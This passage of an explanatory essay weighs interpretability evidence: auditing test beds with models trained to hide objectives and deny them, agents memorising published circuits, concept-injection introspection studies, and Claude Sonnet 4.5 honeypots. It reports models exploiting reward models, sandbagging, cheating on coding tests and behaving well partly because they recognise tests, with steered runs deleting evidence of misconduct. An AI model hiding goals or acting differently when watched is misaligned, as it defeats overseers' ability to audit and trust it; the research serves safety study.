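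Among the altered circuits in language models, the median misranking under ordinary patching lowered agreement by only one percentage point. The agreement test also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it may distort the comparison in the same way. Matching the model's answers is only a minimum requirement for recovering its mechanism.

### Models with something to hide

A third kind of test bed plants a behaviour instead of an algorithm. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, and that SAEs were among their tools. But each person can take such a test only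 once, because afterwards they know the answer, and *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* adds that auditors vary in skill.

AI agents can repeat the game. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or invented documents, then trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

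With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used another model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Steering a model towards honesty cut the agent's overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

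SAEs did help in one case. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. Two tools that needed no internal access found it in 15. In another case, SAE features gave the agent a useful clue by pointing to competitive programming, but it never worked out that the model was cheating on coding tests. Internal access helps more in other games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which auditors without it failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

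*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled how much a model reveals about itself. It trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a random rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent.

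| What the agent had | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance of each fact, from gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| A program that tries out possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

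Each figure is uncertain by about two points. Only the gradient methods consistently beat the agent that had only decisions. SAE scores were no better than chance at identifying which facts a rule used. The last row is sobering for interpretability because that program did not use the model's internals. However, it was given the form of the rules, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

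### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a much larger advantage for internal access and gave a reason to distrust it. They studied 33 models, each given extra training on one narrow subject. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after this training and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Adding this difference back while the model wrote produced text like the training data. A model trained to love cats mentioned them when asked for a joke about a barista.

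An agent that saw these differences identified the general subject for 91% of the models when allowed five questions, while an agent without them identified it for 39% when allowed 50. But ordinary chat training left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues think the narrow training overfits because every example has the same subject, which makes it easier for the model to keep that subject active all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the agents could reliably name more than the general subject. A method's score on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence of how well it finds behaviour learned in ordinary training.

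Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the way a quirk is trained into a model affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. They used seven training methods to give two one-billion-parameter models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. They then tested several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when it had been worked into the model's original training data, the most realistic of the methods. Copying a quirk by training a second model on the first one's answers lowered the average to 16.3%. Mixing in unrelated data, the proposed remedy, had no consistent effect. In eight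 comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four.

Methods without internal access have a similar problem, because some models describe their planted behaviours more readily than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on 163 models with planted biases. The more readily a model described its bias, the more often an auditor without internal tools found it, with a correlation of 0.79. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether any tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports no clear gains to AI agents from activation oracles in practice.

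### Agents that remember the answer

Published circuits can be unreliable tests for AI agents that do interpretability research, because the underlying models may have memorized the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its answers matched the published ones fairly well. But when they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their jobs. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

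Claude's memory of the task was easy to miss, because during the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task and seldom used the published names for the heads. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues blended the experimental results with shuffled ones. The score barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded about 70%, then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude was not relying on memory alone, but the stability before it could mean either that Claude was partly remembering or that it could still make out the pattern.

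The published answers can also be wrong. One head in a Pythia model is labeled a "previous token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the label would lose points. Random planted rules like those in *Pando* avoid both problems, at least until a later model trains on the published data.

### From a test bed to a new claim

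A test bed can supply the likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate) for Bayes' rule. Suppose a researcher has two circuits of equal size, A and B, and no reason to prefer either. Her faithfulness score favours A, so she claims A reproduces the model better.

Among circuits that automated methods found in InterpBench networks, Geng and colleagues' score misranked 8.7% of pairs under ordinary patching. The false-alarm rate is therefore 8.7% and the hit rate is at most 91.3%, because some pairs tied:

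likelihood ratio = 91.3 / 8.7 ≈ 10.5

With the InterpBench figure, even odds become 10.5 to 1, a probability of about 91%. But the researcher is studying a pretrained language model, where the score misranked 18.0% of pairs. That makes the ratio 82 / 18, or about 4.6, and the probability 82%. Using the InterpBench figure would more than double the apparent strength of her evidence. If she had replaced activations with zeros, the misranking rate would have been 41.2% and the probability only 59%. The figure for language models comes from four tasks, so it may not apply to others.

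Many test beds report a hit rate, such as AuditBench's 58.0%, but not the false-positive rate that this calculation also needs. If the same agent, with its ten guesses, would wrongly attribute a given behaviour to 5% of ordinary models, then a guess naming that behaviour has a likelihood ratio of about 12. If it would do so for 40% of them, the ratio is about 1.5 and the guess provides almost no evidence.

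A low hit rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Szablewski and colleagues' activation oracles almost never reported a quirk that belonged to a different model, so a positive report from them is strong evidence. But if a model has a 50% chance of having a certain quirk and the oracles don't find it, that chance falls to 37% with a hit rate of 41.1%, and only to 47% with the 10.8% hit rate from the more realistic training.

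The rates also depend on how a method is used. If a researcher tries four methods on a new model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, and reports whichever one finds something, her search has a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

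## How does the weighing go for two recent findings about Claude models?

Researchers rarely have a test bed for the exact claim they make about a commercial model, so readers have to rely on the researchers' controls, other teams' attempts to repeat the result, and what became of similar claims. Two findings from Anthropic are good cases to practise on. The first is that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can sometimes report a concept that a researcher has put into their activations. The second is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well on safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

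### Injected thoughts in Claude Opus

A chatbot's statements about its inner life are weak evidence of what happens inside it, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by inserting a state whose content he knew. For each of 50 words, he recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added one of the resulting vectors to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

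A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Without the requirement on order, a model steered towards "ocean" could notice the odd word in its own reply and infer an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. With no injection, the commercial Claude models claimed a detection in 0 of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%.

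Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. Injection might make the model say yes to anything, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim a detection so that it could mention the concept, so he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked only at about four times the strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, but the words the model then named followed no pattern, which is an early hint that the model reacts more to a disturbance than to its content.

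He concludes only that current models have "some functional introspective awareness", and that it is highly unreliable. By his definition, a report shows introspective awareness if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, does not draw on the model's earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of the state as a state. He had only indirect evidence for the last condition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns that a term such as "introspective awareness" invites a stronger reading than this.

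### The same experiment on open models

One researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama, and got 0 successes in 400 trials, with no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. The 400 trials used two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126. Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100 also had no successes. The researcher ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save money, which might have affected the results.

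Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts and found a positive result. With the injection at layer 30, Llama claimed a detection in 31.7% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%, with no false positives in 50 control trials. At layer 80, it named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. If the true rate at layer 84 was also 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. Trials that share two concepts are not independent, which makes zero successes more likely. The two results therefore conflict much less than they seem to, because the null study mostly tested layers where Llama hardly responds.

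Lederman and Mahowald's result also changes what the finding means. They ran the same test on Qwen3-235B, another large open model. When it claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen claimed detections about as often, but for injections in a later layer it mentioned the injected concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what it was, and that continued injection often produces the right word.

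Even detection was less specific than it first seemed. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more yes answers at such settings to the question about injected thoughts than to any of these control questions.

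Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*) object that the model's state in Lindsey's trials is unusual exactly when its activations have been altered, so accuracy can't show which of the two its reports track. They added a third kind of trial, which used the prompt's wording to push the model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues also point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations are unusually large could detect injections reliably without any self-monitoring.

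Two further studies of open models disagree about a subtler signal, a small shift towards "yes" in a model's scores for its next word. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on LessWrong, examined 14 open models and found that injection also shifted the scores towards "yes" on unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". Averaged over all the models, the shift was no larger for the question about injected thoughts than for the unrelated ones. The post's explanation is that injection makes a model less certain of whatever it was going to answer.

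Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before the model answered. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied any injection in its replies, but its internal scores moved towards "yes". Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised this sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%. When identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, the model recovered 43% of the information that perfect identification would give. A general drift towards uncertainty would not produce that result, which is the best evidence in open models that some of the content survives. Their follow-up post, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reports that vague, poetic prompts about echoes and resonance also strengthened the signal, so the prompt doesn't have to contain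 accurate information to have this effect.

### A circuit for detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts responsible. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check, but the team worked on open models and published its code in the introspection-mechanisms repository.

They traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. "Evidence carriers" respond to an injected vector soon after the layer where it enters, and different vectors activate different carriers. The carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise promote the answer "No". Mostly separate parts of the later layers name the concept. This circuit fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that a model can detect an injection without identifying it.

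Macar and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors merely point in a direction that promotes "yes". They divided 500 concepts into those Gemma detected often and those it seldom detected, then swapped parts of their vectors. Replacing the component along the direction that best separates the groups lowered detection of the often-detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything else lowered it to 44.4%. If a single direction explained the whole effect, the second replacement would not have lowered detection, so the computation is more complicated than a bias towards "yes".

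The base version of Gemma had a false positive rate of about 42%, and its detection rate in trials with an injection was no higher. OLMo, another open model, could detect injections only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that safety training, which teaches models to deny having inner states, hides part of the ability to detect injections.

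### When should a finding carry over to another model?

Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) offers a way to decide whether the null result in Llama refutes Lindsey's finding or limits its scope. A mechanistic claim concerns one model with a particular design, starting weights and training data, so researchers who extend it to other models have to say which models they mean and in what respect the mechanism should match. Trott lists five respects, and the evidence on injected concepts is uneven across them.

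| What might match | Evidence on detecting injected concepts |
|---|---|
| Function: the parts do the same job | Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama all report some injections with almost no false positives |
| Development: the mechanism appears at the same stage of training | Base versions of Claude, Gemma and OLMo can't tell injections from controls |
| Position: the mechanism sits at a similar depth | The best injection layer is about two thirds of the way through Claude, 60% through Gemma and a quarter through Llama |
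| Relation: the parts connect in the same way | Researchers have traced carriers and gates in Gemma, but not in Claude |
| Configuration: the parts occupy similar regions of the weights | Nobody has compared them |

Trott tested the scheme on attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine separately trained copies of each of four Pythia models. The heads appeared in every copy after roughly two billion tokens of training, but in different layers. If the position of these heads varies between copies that differ only in their random starting weights, there is little reason to expect Llama to respond at the depth that works in Claude. The null result in Llama refutes the claim that any post-trained model of this size will detect these two concepts two thirds of the way through its layers, but it doesn't make the claim about Claude more or less likely.

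The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the positive results. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and different systems often do the same job in different ways. Finding carriers and gates in Gemma makes a similar circuit in Claude plausible but doesn't show that one exists. Claude may also be better than open models at telling an injection from a strange prompt, but only Anthropic can test that because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations.

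The weak reading of Lindsey's finding is that injecting a concept into Opus 4 or 4.1 at the right strength and layer sometimes makes the model report an injected thought, and that otherwise it almost never reports one. This claim is close to the measurement, and later work has seldom overturned measurements. It held up in a control for yes-bias, and independent researchers have seen the same pattern in other models. About 95% confidence is reasonable, with the remaining doubt mostly because nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment.

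On the strong reading, Claude recognises what its own states are about and reports them through a representation of those states. This reading should be compared with other claims about how a network carries out a task, and all four of those in the earlier table of retested claims had to change. Adding one imagined success and one imagined failure, a common way to avoid starting at zero, gives the strong reading a starting probability of 1 in 6, or 17%. If the evidence from open models is twice as likely when the strong reading is false as when it is true, that probability falls to about 9%. The checks that could raise it are Singh and colleagues' prompt-only trials, the question about another model, and a search for the circuit, all run on Claude.

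A middle interpretation is that Claude registers a disturbance without recognising its content. It best fits the results from open models and from Lindsey's reversed vectors, and has perhaps a 65% chance of being right.

### A score of zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports misaligned behaviour in none of the 100 scenarios. But in more than 80% of them, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might not behave as well in real situations.

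Anthropic's researchers picked 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model against one vector at a time. In every case, the model remarked on tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to at most 8% to 9%, and with most vectors it stayed between 0% and 5%.

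As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced remarks about tests by less than the chosen features did, and produced no misaligned actions. This rules out the idea that steering strongly along any feature makes the model misbehave, but the control is weak. By the formula for null controls given earlier, a vector that beats ten random ones has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, before correcting for choosing the best of 14. Several of the chosen vectors had some effect, which strengthens the case.

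The researchers matched the random features only to the strength of the SAE features. They scaled the four sentence-pair vectors separately, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team says one of these gave the best result. The strongest effect therefore had no control matched to its strength.

It is unclear how much a comparison with random directions shows. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B along a direction meant to reduce flattery, and scaled every comparison direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The real direction beat all 320 random ones. That was easy, because in a space with so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. They then rebuilt the direction 320 times from the same examples, each time reversing a random selection of the example pairs. Four of the rebuilt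 directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed the threshold they had fixed in advance. All four pointed almost the same way as the real direction, so a good direction can fail this control too. Anthropic's random SAE features are a better comparison than arbitrary directions, since SAEs learn features from the model's own activations, but none of those features came from prompts like the ones behind the chosen vectors.

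The effect also varied between tests. On 50 research-sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on the test and never misbehaved without steering, and steering produced misaligned actions in only one or a few of the 50. On a set about financial crimes, where it remarked on a test only 10% of the time, steering produced no misbehaviour. A version from partway through training was more sensitive to the steering than the final model. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and that training also improved its behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising them.

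### What the label has to mean

The phrase "suppressing evaluation awareness" covers at least three claims, and each needs the label to mean something different.

| Claim | What the label has to mean | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering against these vectors reduced remarks about tests and, on the honeypots, increased misaligned actions | Nothing, since any name for the vectors would do | 90% |
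| Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests | The vectors carry that recognition, and steering changed behaviour by weakening it | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave about 8% of the time if it took the scenarios for real | The vectors carry that recognition and nothing else, and steering removed all of it | 5% |

The 60% depends on whether the vectors represent anything besides recognising a test. Anthropic considered whether they might also represent behaving ethically, so that steering against them weakened both. It thought this less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be less reassured in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, they found neurons whose activity changes when the model's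 written reasoning mentions a test. Only 3 of the 147 sentences they used to find the neurons contained explicit refusals. But holding the neurons at their usual level made the model refuse harmful requests less often, even on questions where it never mentioned a test. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons reduced the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when random neurons were held instead.

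They then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct effect on refusal, which restored about half of the lost refusals. They estimate that 48% to 57% of the drop came from that direct effect and 4% to 10% from the missing remarks about tests. Unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39% to 47%. These percentages can't be applied to Claude, because QwQ-32B is a different model and refusing a harmful request is different from declining to delete evidence. But the experiment shows that this kind of direct effect, which Anthropic could not rule out, does occur in a real model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the method, since in Olmo3-32B the results for a learned evaluation-awareness direction closely tracked those for a random one.

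Some evidence favours the middle claim. Anthropic checked 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among those with no remark about a test, four of the SAE features were slightly better than chance at predicting which replies were misaligned, so the features have a weak connection to ordinary behaviour. Steering can also work when researchers already know how a model behaves in deployment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to behave differently during evaluations, and Feng and colleagues report that steering one such model made it act more as it would in deployment.

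The claim about 8% deserves much less weight, because the figure is the highest of 14 results. Anthropic's researchers also tuned the steering strength to maximise visible effects without making the text incoherent. In their example, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning aloud first, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. They suggest that steering may have made the model take every available action, or may have somewhat damaged its reasoning. Steering could also have left some recognition in place, in which case 8% would be too low.

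### Judging a finding by a task it helps with

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a bolder conclusion from the same experiment in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which used the experiment as its main example for a change of direction. The team describes the experiment as revealing that Sonnet 4.5 did show "misalignment" (the quotation marks are the team's) at a rate of roughly 8%, which is the third claim in the table. It also says that the model deliberately chose the ethical action to pass the tests. Anthropic does not claim this, and notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

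The team had spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks and was disappointed with the progress. It now proposes judging research by proxy tasks, which have checkable results and stand in for goals nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently under evaluation, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team also recommends trying the simplest method first and moving to a complicated one only if it fails. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, a vector from a single pair of sentences did better than SAE features, despite years of work on SAEs.

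The team's own experience with SAEs is a good argument for the approach. For months it improved how accurately SAEs reproduce activations, without learning whether this made them more useful. It found out by trying them on tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where, as described earlier, probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes. A task can also test understanding directly, for instance by having a researcher predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively.

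The main objection, which the team also raises, is that success on a proxy may not carry over to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is vulnerable to the same problem. If success means that misaligned actions appear when researchers suppress the awareness vector, a vector that directly weakens the model's ethics would count as a success, as would one that removes its suspicion. Such a proxy could steer researchers towards the most damaging vector. The team calls separating real awareness effects from side effects a "core difficulty", and proposes to keep testing the proxy on different data and replace it when it stops tracking the goal.

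A task gives strong evidence only when a false explanation would fail it. Opening a locked file with a guessed password shows that the guess was right, but making a model misbehave doesn't show why it behaved well before. A better task for the second claim in the table would be to predict how Sonnet 4.5 acts in realistic situations that it doesn't take for tests, and then check the prediction.

### The same finding in three uses

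Acting on a claim is worthwhile when the odds that it is true exceed the loss if it is false divided by the gain if it is true. The amounts below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds are.

Suppose a week of work on a lead would save a researcher a net nine weeks if the lead were true. A 10% chance of that is enough to justify the week. The strong reading of the introspection finding has close to that chance of being true, so running Singh and colleagues' trials on Claude would be a sensible use of a week. So would repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment with Feng and colleagues' method, which could separate the effect of awareness from a direct effect on behaviour.

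In an audit, the finding is one piece of evidence among several, and, as with the activation oracles, a positive report is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has injected a concept into a model, and the model reports an injection 20% of the time when there is one and 3% of the time when there isn't. A yes would raise her estimate to 87%, while a no would lower it only to 45%. These rates apply to injected concepts under a prompt that explains the procedure. She can't infer from them how often a model would report a hidden goal it acquired in training.

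For Sonnet 4.5, a 60% chance that the good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests is reason enough to discount the score of zero and build more realistic tests. Anthropic drew that conclusion and also used behavioural audits and testing by outside groups. The unchanged score on the financial-crime scenarios should reassure an auditor much less, because the steering may not have affected the model's recognition that those scenarios were tests.

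When a decision rests on one finding alone, the confidence required can be out of reach. If releasing an unsafe model would do 50 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, the company needs odds of 50 to 1, or about 98% confidence, that the model is safe. Neither finding reaches that level even on its weakest reading, and the weakest readings concern how steered models respond to invented prompts, which a release decision doesn't depend on. With the best vector suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. A company that released a model based only on that comparison would be treating 8% as the rate to expect outside the tests, and that claim deserves about 5% confidence.
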